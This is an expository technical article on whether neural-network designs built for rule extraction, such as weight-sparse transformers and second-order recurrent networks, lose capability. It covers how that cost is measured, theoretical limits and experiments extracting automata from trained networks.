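# Do architectures that make learned behavior extractable as rules cost capability?

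## What it means to extract rules from a network, and how to measure the cost

Rule extraction is the translation of a trained neural network into an explicit description that a person can read and run, such as an automaton, a program or a list of if-then conditions. The practice is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, cites studies from the 1990s that turned small sequence-processing networks into automata. Most networks are hard to translate this way, but some architectures (the layout of a network's parts and any constraints on them) are designed to make it easier. The capability cost is the performance lost by choosing one of these architectures over an ordinary network, or the extra computing needed to make up the loss.

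Published views differ widely on how much is lost when a network is built so that rules can be extracted from it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, writing mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained readable language models at OpenAI and estimated that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Both may well be right, because they concern different data, different kinds of rule and different measures of what is lost. These terms need to be defined before the numbers can be interpreted.

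### Why an ordinary network resists reading

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations carried out by connected units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values that reach it and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the network's input. The weights, often billions of them, are the numbers that training adjusts, and each one sets the strength of the connection between two neurons.

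Anyone with a network's file can print every weight and activation, but individual numbers do not correspond to individual ideas. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that each neuron in an ordinary "dense" network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to have many distinct functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the illustrative example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

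The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied networks small enough to draw, including one with five features and only two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others. If each feature is rare, two seldom occur together and the interference does little harm. The network can then represent more features, but readers can no longer match each neuron to a single feature. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because neurons with several meanings can also arise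 in networks that have room for every feature.

### What extracted rules look like

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s. One of them admits every string that does not contain three 0s in a row, and four states are enough to recognize it:

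| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 0 just before (start) | One 0 | No 0 | Yes |
| One 0 | Two 0s | No 0 | Yes |
| Two 0s | Failed | No 0 | Yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

A recurrent network processes a sequence symbol by symbol and carries a vector of activations forward. To extract such a table from the network, researchers record this vector at every step, group the vectors into a finite number of clusters, and treat each cluster as a state. They fill in the table with the symbols that lead from cluster to cluster, then use a standard procedure to merge redundant states.

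A program can express steps that would be clumsy as a table. Suppose a language model has to finish a piece of Python code in which a string opened with either a double or a single quote after a bracket. The rule fits in four lines:

```
def close_string(tokens):
    for t in reversed(tokens):
        if t == '("': return '")'
        if t == "('": return "')"
```

Some researchers write programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

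A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that suffices for one task. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections for this same quote-closing task. One neuron in an early layer has a positive activation on either kind of opening quote. A neighboring neuron is positive on the double quote and negative on the single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the "any quote" signal to locate the opening mark and copies the "which quote" signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The four-line program paraphrases this circuit but omits which weights carry out each step.

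Rule lists are the most familiar form. An example from Rudin predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list directly in data from Broward County, Florida, without a neural network. The list was about as accurate there as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that has more than 130 input factors. Rule lists extracted from networks have the same form but are often much longer.

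### Extracting from an ordinary network, or designing for extraction

Wang and colleagues formally define an extraction method as one that takes a trained network and a data set and returns a rule, meaning another function with the same kinds of inputs and outputs. This leaves the network unchanged, so extracting rules from an ordinary network doesn't reduce capability as long as the network still produces the outputs and the rules only document its behavior. Capability can fall only if the rules replace the network, and even then it doesn't have to. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts small classifiers into complete rule lists that reproduce every output, so each list is exactly as accurate as its network. These lists are long, and shortening them makes them easier to understand but slightly less accurate.

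Designing a network for extraction constrains it during training, which shapes what it learns. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero at each training step, eventually leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Other designs use a discrete bottleneck, a layer that forces information through a finite set of codes or choices. A concept bottleneck instead makes the output depend on scores for human-named concepts, and neurosymbolic designs use trainable layers whose units are logical operations or rules. The loss of capability from each design occurs whether or not anyone reads the resulting network. In return, more of the network can be interpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, which is not true of dense models.

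Gao and colleagues took a middle approach. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps translating between their activations, so that the sparse model might serve as an explanation of the dense one. The dense model keeps its full capability, but the difficulty is then establishing whether the sparse model represents it accurately.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often the extracted rules give the same output as the network. For a classifier, *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) defines it as the share of cases in which the rules and the model assign the same label. Faithfulness is whether the rules describe the network's computation, not only its outputs. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects many competing formal definitions of both, and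 *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls something close to faithfulness "internal fidelity" and notes how hard it is to assess.

A rule can agree with a network on almost every case and still be wrong about what the network computes. For example, a bank might have a network that refuses anyone whose income is below $20,000, and no other input affects its output. Of the bank's last 1,000 applicants, 300 earned less than that, of whom 298 rented their homes and two owned them. The other 700 were all owners. The extracted rule "refuse renters" agrees with the network on 998 of the 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 99.8%, but it would refuse a renter who earns $60,000, whom the network would approve. If the bank opened a branch in a city where well-paid people rent, fidelity would fall sharply, although neither the network nor the rule had changed.

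Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score that used only those two could have produced the same pattern.

Changing one factor at a time would have exposed the bank's bad rule, whereas more test cases of the same kind would not. Tests of faithfulness apply the same principle inside the network. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency: the parts an explanation names are necessary if disabling them breaks the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when everything else is disabled. The quote-closing circuit passes both tests when disabling a unit means freezing it at its average activation. Gao and colleagues concede, however, that their circuits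 do not fully meet a stricter standard, in which any value the unit normally takes must work as a replacement.

### Four ways to measure capability cost

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It suits classifiers for tabular data or images, where a percentage point has a practical meaning. It is less informative for language models, because two models of quite different quality can both do well on an easy test.

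Researchers who train language models therefore prefer the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a text. A lower loss is better. One can compare the losses of models that have the same number of parameters (weights) or that were trained with the same amount of compute (arithmetic). Wang and colleagues matched their recurrent networks on parameters, with about 1,220 each for five of the seven grammars. Matching on parameters is ambiguous for sparse models, because one can count all the weights or only the nonzero ones, and the two counts can differ a thousandfold.

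The compute multiplier turns a gap in loss into a price. It is the number of times more compute an extractable model needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary one:

M(L) = C_extractable(L) / C_ordinary(L)

where C(L) is the training compute that a design needs to reach loss L. Much of the literature uses the inverse quantity, the compute-equivalent gain. In the definition of Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2 means the same loss with half the compute, so a multiplier of 10 is a gain of one tenth. To estimate either, one trains both designs at several budgets and draws a curve of loss against the logarithm of compute for each. *LeRoPE* (2026), a study of a small change to transformers, joins the measured points with straight lines and looks up the compute at which the baseline's curve reaches the variant's loss.

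The conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. In an invented example, two language models have 100 million parameters each. The ordinary one uses 10 units of compute and reaches a loss of 3.10. The extractable one needs ten times as much arithmetic per training step, so it uses 100 units, and it reaches 3.12. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ordinary design's loss by 0.10.

| Measure | Ordinary | Extractable | Apparent cost |
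|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on an easy task | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| Loss at equal parameters | 3.10 | 3.12 | 0.02 |
| Loss at equal compute (100 units) | 3.00 | 3.12 | 0.12 |
| Compute to reach a loss of 3.12 | 6.3 units | 100 units | multiplier of about 16 |

A reader who saw only the top two rows would call the extractable design nearly free.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) gives a similar example from a real model. It replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction built from a few active features out of 16 million. By one common score, the reconstruction preserved 98.2% of performance. But that score defines zero as the performance left after removing the activations entirely, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. The altered GPT-4 performed only as well as a language model trained with 10% of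 GPT-4's pretraining compute, a multiplier of about 10.

The multiplier also depends on scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute rather than a constant. If the extractable design's loss in the invented example falls by only 0.05 for each tenfold increase in compute, that design needs 10,000 units to reach a loss of 3.02, while the ordinary design needs about 63. The multiplier has then grown from 16 to about 160. A multiplier measured on small models can therefore be far too low for large ones, or too high if the curves converge.

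### What a fair comparison needs

The losses of the two designs are comparable only if both train on the same data, in the same quantity and split into the same tokens. Gao and colleagues, for instance, trained their sparse models on synthetic Python code with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so the loss of those models can't be compared with that of a published model trained on web text. The comparison requires a dense model trained on the same code.

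Rudin objects to one part of this condition, the fixed data set. She argues that analysts who can read a model find and correct errors in their data, so a comparison on fixed data leaves out the main advantage of readable models. In her work on failures of New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while reading the models and reprocessing the data brought larger gains. Her objection is sound for projects of that sort, but a fixed-data comparison is still needed because it is the only way to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of better data.

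Equal tuning is easier to neglect. Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Research on optimizers, the procedures that compute those steps, shows how much these settings matter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-examined new optimizers whose inventors had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the standard one. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used baseline gave a speedup of up to 2 times. Against a well-tuned baseline, no rival's speedup exceeded 1.4 times, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Even this shrinkage may partly reflect tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) obtained steady speedups up to 1.4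 billion parameters with a better rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones, but the speedups faded under poorer rules.

Poor tuning can distort the measured capability gap between a readable architecture and an ordinary one. The gap looks too small if the ordinary baseline is poorly tuned, and too large if the readable model uses settings borrowed from ordinary networks, since its best settings may be quite different. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, and searched for the best rate in every experiment. Wen and colleagues add that models should be compared only at the end of training, because their loss curves can cross more than once before then.

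Finally, the ordinary baseline must be the same general type of network, with the same budget and no handicap. Rudin mocks comparisons of a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network, and notes that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model. Comparing a modern readable design with an outdated ordinary network is the opposite mistake, and it biases the result just as much in favor of readability.

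Evidence about capability loss can also come from sources other than such a comparison. Theory can show that a class of designs must lose some capability. Small experiments with known answers, such as the Tomita grammars, can show whether the extracted rules are correct. Language-model training runs can measure how much capability a design loses at a given scale, and benchmarks on real data can show whether the loss matters in practice. Interventions on a network's internals can show whether the rules accurately describe the network.

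## What theory says a readable network must give up

Making a network readable rules some networks out, and theorists have tried to work out what is lost with them. Some of their results hold unconditionally, while others rest on unproved conjectures about computation that may be false. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the many limits researchers had derived from it, which have now lost their support. The main arguments about readable networks do not depend on the hypothesis.

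### Fitting the data and predicting new cases

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, take any class of models and suppose that someone has marked some of them as interpretable without looking at the training data. A learner then picks the model with the fewest errors on that data. Restricting the learner to the marked models cannot reduce its training errors, because the full class contains every marked model. This result holds for any definition of interpretability and does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

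Constraining a network to be readable can raise or lower its error rate on new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues split this error into approximation error, which is the error rate of the best model in the allowed class, and estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a worse model because the training sample is finite. A constraint can raise the approximation error but never lower it. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample. The standard upper limit on estimation error is proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

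In an invented example, the best ordinary model is wrong on 5% of new cases and the best readable one on 7%. With 1,000 training examples, estimation error adds 6 points to the ordinary design's error rate and 2 to the readable one's, so the readable design is more accurate, with 9% error against 11%. With a million examples, both estimation errors shrink about 32-fold, and the ordinary design is more accurate, with 5.2% error against 7.1%.

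Large language models are closer to the second case. They are usually trained on most of their text only once, so their losses on training text and new text are close, and there is little overfitting for a constraint to reduce. Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case in which the readable class may lose its advantage at a smaller amount of data. If the ordinary class contains a nearly perfect model and the readable class does not, the ordinary class's estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to d/m.

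The argument applies only when the readable class is a subset of the ordinary one. This holds for sparse and dense transformers of equal width, because a sparse transformer is a dense one with most weights set to zero. If a wide sparse transformer is compared with a narrow dense one that has the same number of nonzero weights, neither class contains the other, so theory alone can't rank them.

### When many models fit about equally well

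The approximation error need not rise. On many data sets, quite different models make about the same number of errors. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that when there are many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

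They define the Rashomon set as every model whose training loss is within a small tolerance of the best:

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ }

Here F is the class of models, L is the training loss and θ is the tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% as a typical drop in accuracy. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F that is in the Rashomon set.

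Semenova and colleagues first consider an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, judged on the whole population, not just the training data. Then a simple class of 526 models has a 99% chance of containing one that nearly matches the best complex model, up to sampling error. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models.

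A more realistic theorem drops the random sampling, since readable models are not a random sample. It assumes instead that the loss is smooth, changing by at most K per unit of distance between models' predictions, and that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. The simple model's loss is then at most Kδ higher. A Rashomon set with room for many separate neighborhoods therefore contains many simple models.

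The argument depends mostly on the assumption about neighbors. Approximation theory justifies that assumption for smooth functions of a few variables, but it is disputed whether any set of rules short enough to read lies that close to a good language model. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest comparing several standard algorithms instead. If these perform about equally well on a data set, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a readable model worthwhile. They also enlarged classes of decision trees and polynomials step by step on 52 public data sets. On all 52, training error fell at first and then leveled off, while the proportion of good models shrank.

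Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when two defendants with the same record behave differently after release. Noise makes it harder to tell good models apart and leads analysts toward simpler model classes, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. By contrast, the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always the same. Rudin counts computer vision and language among the problems without noise and agrees that very complex networks dominate there.

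Her argument therefore offers little reassurance about language models. Predicting the next token is noisy by her definition, since a text can continue in many ways, but with enough training text, even small differences in loss between models become measurable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the Rashomon effect differently. It argues that large networks can reach the same performance with different internal mechanisms, so training might as well steer toward a readable one. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the networks that perform well are readable.

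Even if a good readable model exists, finding it may be hard. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three "and" conditions joined by "or". Unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers expect, no algorithm can always learn such a rule in polynomial time and output it in that form. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm may output a longer formula built from "or" statements about three inputs at a time. With 100 input bits there are 8 million such statements, and the result may be much harder to read. This limit concerns the worst case, and Rudin reports that current algorithms find accurate, sparse decision trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

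### When the rules are longer than the network

A network may also translate into more rules than anyone could read. For example, a majority vote among 21 bits outputs 1 if at least 11 bits are on. A single threshold unit, a neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level, computes this with 21 weights of 1 and a threshold of 11.

A plain list of conditions has to name the winning groups one by one: "if bits 1 to 11 are on, output 1", "if bits 1 to 10 and bit 12 are on, output 1", and so on. The number of ways to choose 11 bits from 21 is

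21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

No shorter list of this kind exists. Some condition must accept each input with exactly 11 bits on. If that condition did not require all 11 bits, it would still accept the input after a bit it ignores was switched off, which is wrong because only 10 bits would be on. Each group of 11 therefore needs its own condition. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, and the number of conditions grows quickly with the number of bits. A vote among 41 bits needs about 269 billion. A decision tree is no better, because each of its paths to an output of 1 is a condition of the same kind.

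Richer rule languages remove the problem. "At least 11 of these 21 bits are on" is a single line in any language that can count. A scorecard that gives one point per bit does the same job. An automaton that reads the bits in order only has to remember how many have been on so far, up to 11. Rules can also build on earlier rules, such as "at least 3 of the first 5 bits are on". The best language depends on the task, as a comparison with parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) makes clear:

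| Rule language | Majority of 21 bits | Parity of 21 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of conditions on bits | 352,716 conditions | 1,048,576 conditions |
| One weighted sum with a threshold | 21 weights | Impossible |
| Finite automaton | 12 states | 2 states |
| Rules that build on earlier rules | At most 231 rules | 21 rules |

A design that permits only short plain lists can represent neither function, while one that permits counting or automata loses nothing on them.

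However, an automaton can be far larger than an equivalent transformer. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied simplified transformers in which each attention head selects exactly one position. For each number n, they constructed a transformer that accepts only a complete record of a 2^n-bit binary counter running from all 0s to all 1s. The shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. An automaton that accepts anything must accept some text no longer than its number of states, because a longer text makes it revisit a state, and the symbols read between the two visits could be removed. The equivalent automaton therefore needs about 2^(2^n) states, which is over 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

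This gap in size is also unconditional, but it concerns transformers constructed for the proof, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training would ever produce one. They construct these transformers by converting small, readable programs written in a Boolean version of RASP, so the same behavior has a short program even though it has no short automaton.

A short program can still be hard to check. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether two deterministic automata accept the same texts. The same question is provably intractable for these transformers, and for the Boolean programs it is intractable even to decide whether a program accepts at least one text. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case time is doubly exponential. Someone who wants guarantees about a network, not just a description of it, may therefore prefer a weaker rule language.

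### Giving every feature its own dimension

Superposition lets a network store more features in a layer of a given width. A layer with n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. If k other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with any one feature is about √(k/1000). This is 0.1 when k is 10, which a threshold can filter out, but 1 when k is 1,000, which is as large as the signal. Such a layer could therefore store 100,000 features if only about 10 are active at a time.

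Without superposition, a layer needs a separate neuron for each of those features, so keeping them all makes it 100 times wider. If the next layer is equally wide and fully connected to this one, the number of weights between them rises from 1 million to 10 billion. If the width stays at 1,000, the network must drop 99,000 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows this on a small scale: when all five features were frequent, the two-dimensional network kept the two most important and dropped the rest.

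The wide layer needs fewer nonzero weights if most of its connections are unnecessary. If each of the 100,000 features depends on only 10 others, the layer needs a million nonzero weights, as many as the narrow dense one. The amount of computation then depends on how well the hardware can skip the zeros. The limit on perpendicular directions follows from simple geometry, but how much language models rely on superposition is an empirical question. The capacity argument therefore predicts that a readable network must be wider, but not by how much.

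### Tracking state and training in parallel

Large models train quickly because their hardware processes all the positions in a text at once. Each state of a finite automaton depends on the one before, so designs with automaton-like rules might be slow to train, even if they predict just as well.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, analyze this trade-off. A traditional recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, so step 1,000 has to wait for the 999 before it. In a linear recurrence, each input instead selects a matrix that multiplies the state. After four inputs the state is

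h₄ = A₄ A₃ A₂ A₁ h₀

The hardware can compute A₄A₃ and A₂A₁ at the same time and then multiply the results. For 65,536 tokens, this takes 16 rounds instead of 65,536 steps. An automaton can be computed this way because each symbol's column in the transition table can be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s, so step-by-step rules do not in themselves make training slow.

The difficulty is the size of the matrices. With a state of 1,000 numbers, multiplying two full matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Multiplying two diagonal matrices, which have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, takes 1,000. Popular designs such as Mamba use diagonal matrices for this reason, which reduces their ability to track state.

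Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain the loss. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but many tasks depend on order. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two moves the ball to third place, but reversing the order of the swaps moves it to second. A single diagonal layer that only multiplies its state cannot distinguish these sequences, which follows from algebra alone and doesn't rely on a conjecture. If the diagonal entries must also be positive, the layer cannot compute parity either, since the natural solution is to multiply by −1 at every 1.

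Stacking layers weakens this limit in theory but not always in practice. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) describes a combination of diagonal designs that can in principle handle many order-dependent tasks, including the three cups. Yet trained diagonal models often failed on sequences longer than those they were trained on, even with three objects.

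What a readable transformer must give up depends on its numerical precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that their simplified transformers can recognize only what a certain temporal logic can express. That logic cannot express whether a text has an even number of tokens, which a two-state automaton can track. The proof does not rely on unproven conjectures, and related work extends the limit to ordinary attention with fixed precision. The limit assumes, however, that the network knows only the order of the tokens and not their numbered positions.

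If precision may grow slowly with the length of the text, the known limit becomes conditional. Transformers and diagonal linear recurrences then stay within a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with majority gates. Following arbitrary shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody has proved that NC¹ really is larger. If it is, no transformer of fixed depth can simulate every automaton on texts of every length. Merrill and colleagues place the main designs as follows:

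| Design | Can it simulate every finite automaton? | Parallel depth at 65,536 tokens, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | 16 |
| Diagonal linear recurrence (Mamba) | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | 16 |
| Linear recurrence with permutation and diagonal matrices | Yes | 16 |
| Linear recurrence with diagonal plus low-rank matrices (DeltaNet, RWKV-7) | Yes | About 48 |
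| Nonlinear recurrence, slowly growing precision | Yes | About 256 |

Some designs in the middle of the table can thus follow any automaton and still train almost as fast as a transformer. The nonlinear networks can probably do more, but only by giving up parallelism, and that too depends on unproved separations between complexity classes. Merrill and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. Only nonlinear recurrent networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Nonlinear recurrent networks and diagonal-plus-low-rank designs both learned to multiply long chains of matrices, but transformers and Mamba did not. Some multiplicative recurrences have an even closer link to rules. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that linear second-order networks are equivalent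 to weighted automata.

Transformers dominate language modeling despite these limits. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) suggests this is because a transformer can reread its whole input, so it can often look up an answer instead of tracking a state. It can also write out intermediate steps, which carries state forward and extends what it can compute.

Recurrent designs have the opposite weakness. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear recurrences do poorly on tasks that require a lot of recall, because their state has a fixed size. This limit is severe for a finite automaton, which needs 2^100 states to repeat back any string of 100 bits, one for each possible string. A transformer can instead look the bits up in its context.

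## Recurrent networks that multiply state and input

Some recurrent designs can follow any automaton and also have weights laid out like an automaton's transition table. The oldest is the second-order network, which dates from about 1990. An ordinary recurrent network takes one weighted sum of its state and another of its input, adds the two and applies a nonlinear function. A second-order network multiplies every state value by every input value:

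h_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk · h_j(t) · x_k(t) )

Here h_j(t) is the value of state unit j at step t, x_k(t) is the value of input k, and g is a function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight W_ijk sets how strongly state unit j affects state unit i when input k is present.

In most of these experiments the input is one-hot, with a 1 for the current symbol and 0 everywhere else. The terms for all other symbols are then zero, which leaves Σ_j W_ijk h_j inside g, the product of a matrix A_k and the state. The network therefore stores one matrix per symbol and multiplies the state by the current symbol's matrix. Similarly, a finite automaton's transition table has one column of next states per symbol.

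### Parity by hand

Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd", for the number of 1s so far. Let the vector (1, 0) stand for even and (0, 1) for odd, and leave out the function g. A 0 should leave the state alone and a 1 should swap the two states, so the matrices are

```
A_0 = | 1  0 |      A_1 = | 0  1 |
      | 0  1 |            | 1  0 |
```

On the string 1011 the network does the following:

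| Symbol | Matrix | State afterwards | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (1, 0) | even |
| 1 | A_1 | (0, 1) | odd |
| 0 | A_0 | (0, 1) | odd |
| 1 | A_1 | (1, 0) | even |
| 1 | A_1 | (0, 1) | odd |

The automaton can be read directly from the weights. The first column of A_1 is (0, 1), so an input of 1 moves the automaton from even to odd. The second column is (1, 0), so the same input moves it from odd to even.

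A network that only adds its input can't track parity without its nonlinear function. Reading a 0 has to preserve the difference between the even and odd vectors, and reading a 1 has to reverse it. Adding a vector shifts both states by the same amount, so the difference is the same after either symbol. Ordinary recurrent networks can learn parity through the nonlinear function, but then no single matrix contains the rule.

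Training rarely produces such tidy matrices, even in a second-order network. The following version computes parity just as well, with even at (2, 1), odd at (1, 1) and A_0 unchanged:

```
A_1 = | -1  3 |
      |  0  1 |
```

Few people would recognize a swap in those numbers. But the network's states, recorded while it runs, fall on only two points, and most extraction methods use this.

### The equivalence with weighted automata

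Without g, a second-order network is a more general kind of automaton. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that linear second-order networks with one-hot inputs compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata. A weighted automaton has a vector of starting weights, a matrix for each symbol and a set of output weights. It multiplies the starting vector by the matrix for each symbol in the text, in order, then applies the output weights, and returns numbers instead of a yes or no. A network with n hidden units becomes an automaton with n states, and the translation copies the matrices.

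This translation is exact and doesn't reduce capability, but it doesn't guarantee a finite set of rules. For example, a two-unit network could start at (1, 0) and add its first value to its second whenever it reads a 1. After five 1s, its state is (1, 5). This network is a weighted automaton with two states, but no finite automaton can match it because its count can grow without limit.

Most of the experiments on small grammars used networks with a sigmoid or similar activation function, which the theorem does not cover. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a sigmoid second-order network with n + 1 neurons can simulate any n-state automaton at limited precision. Only experiments can show whether training finds such a solution.

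### Two ways to extract an automaton

The most common method is the clustering outlined earlier, which treats each group of similar state vectors as one state of the automaton. The usual algorithm, k-means, assigns each vector to the nearest of K centers and moves the centers until the groups stop changing. For each cluster and input symbol, the transition table lists only the most frequent next cluster. The cluster that contains the starting vector becomes the start state, and a majority vote determines which clusters become accepting states. The last step merges states that give the same answers for every possible continuation of the input.

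If K, the number of clusters, is too small, two different states can share a cluster, and the same symbol then appears to lead from that cluster to two different states. A K that is too large does less harm, because the last step merges the extra clusters. *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) instead divides each neuron's range into equal bins. With two bins per neuron, 30 neurons give about a billion possible cells, which is why later work turned to clustering.

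The other method learns the automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, using the trained network as the teacher. L* first queries the network to find out whether it accepts particular strings. For example, a network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s accepts the empty string, 0 and 11, and rejects 1 and 10. L* puts two strings in the same state if the network gives the same answer for both when any ending tried so far is added to them. In this example, that produces one state for an even number of 1s and another for an odd number. When every one-symbol extension leads to a known state, L* proposes an automaton, which the teacher checks. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it and the network disagree, and L* refines its table of answers.

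Checking whether a network accepts a single string is easy, but comparing the network with an automaton on every string is impossible because there are infinitely many. Dave and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the first counterexamples. L* also becomes slow when the alphabet is large. Because it uses only the network's outputs, the automaton it produces may not resemble the network's internal computation.

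### Results on small grammars

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained second-order networks on strings labeled by whether they belonged to a small language, and extracted rules during or after training. In many cases the extracted grammar classified new strings better than the network did. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks that correctly classified strings of any length, and extracted an automaton from one of them.

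Critics doubted that such extraction was reliable. In 1994 J. F. Kolen argued that nearby states of a recurrent network can later drift far apart, so any division into clusters may be arbitrary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this objection on the seven Tomita grammars. For each grammar they trained ten second-order networks from random starting states and extracted an automaton with every K from 3 to 15, for 130 extractions per grammar. The share of perfectly accurate automata ranged from 50% to 100% and averaged 75%. Most failures came from small values of K. With a large enough K, the random starting state made almost no difference, which answers Kolen's objection for these grammars.

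The extracted automata sometimes had one or two more states than the textbook ones. The extra states rejected strings shorter than any in the training data, an accidental rule that test accuracy would not have revealed.

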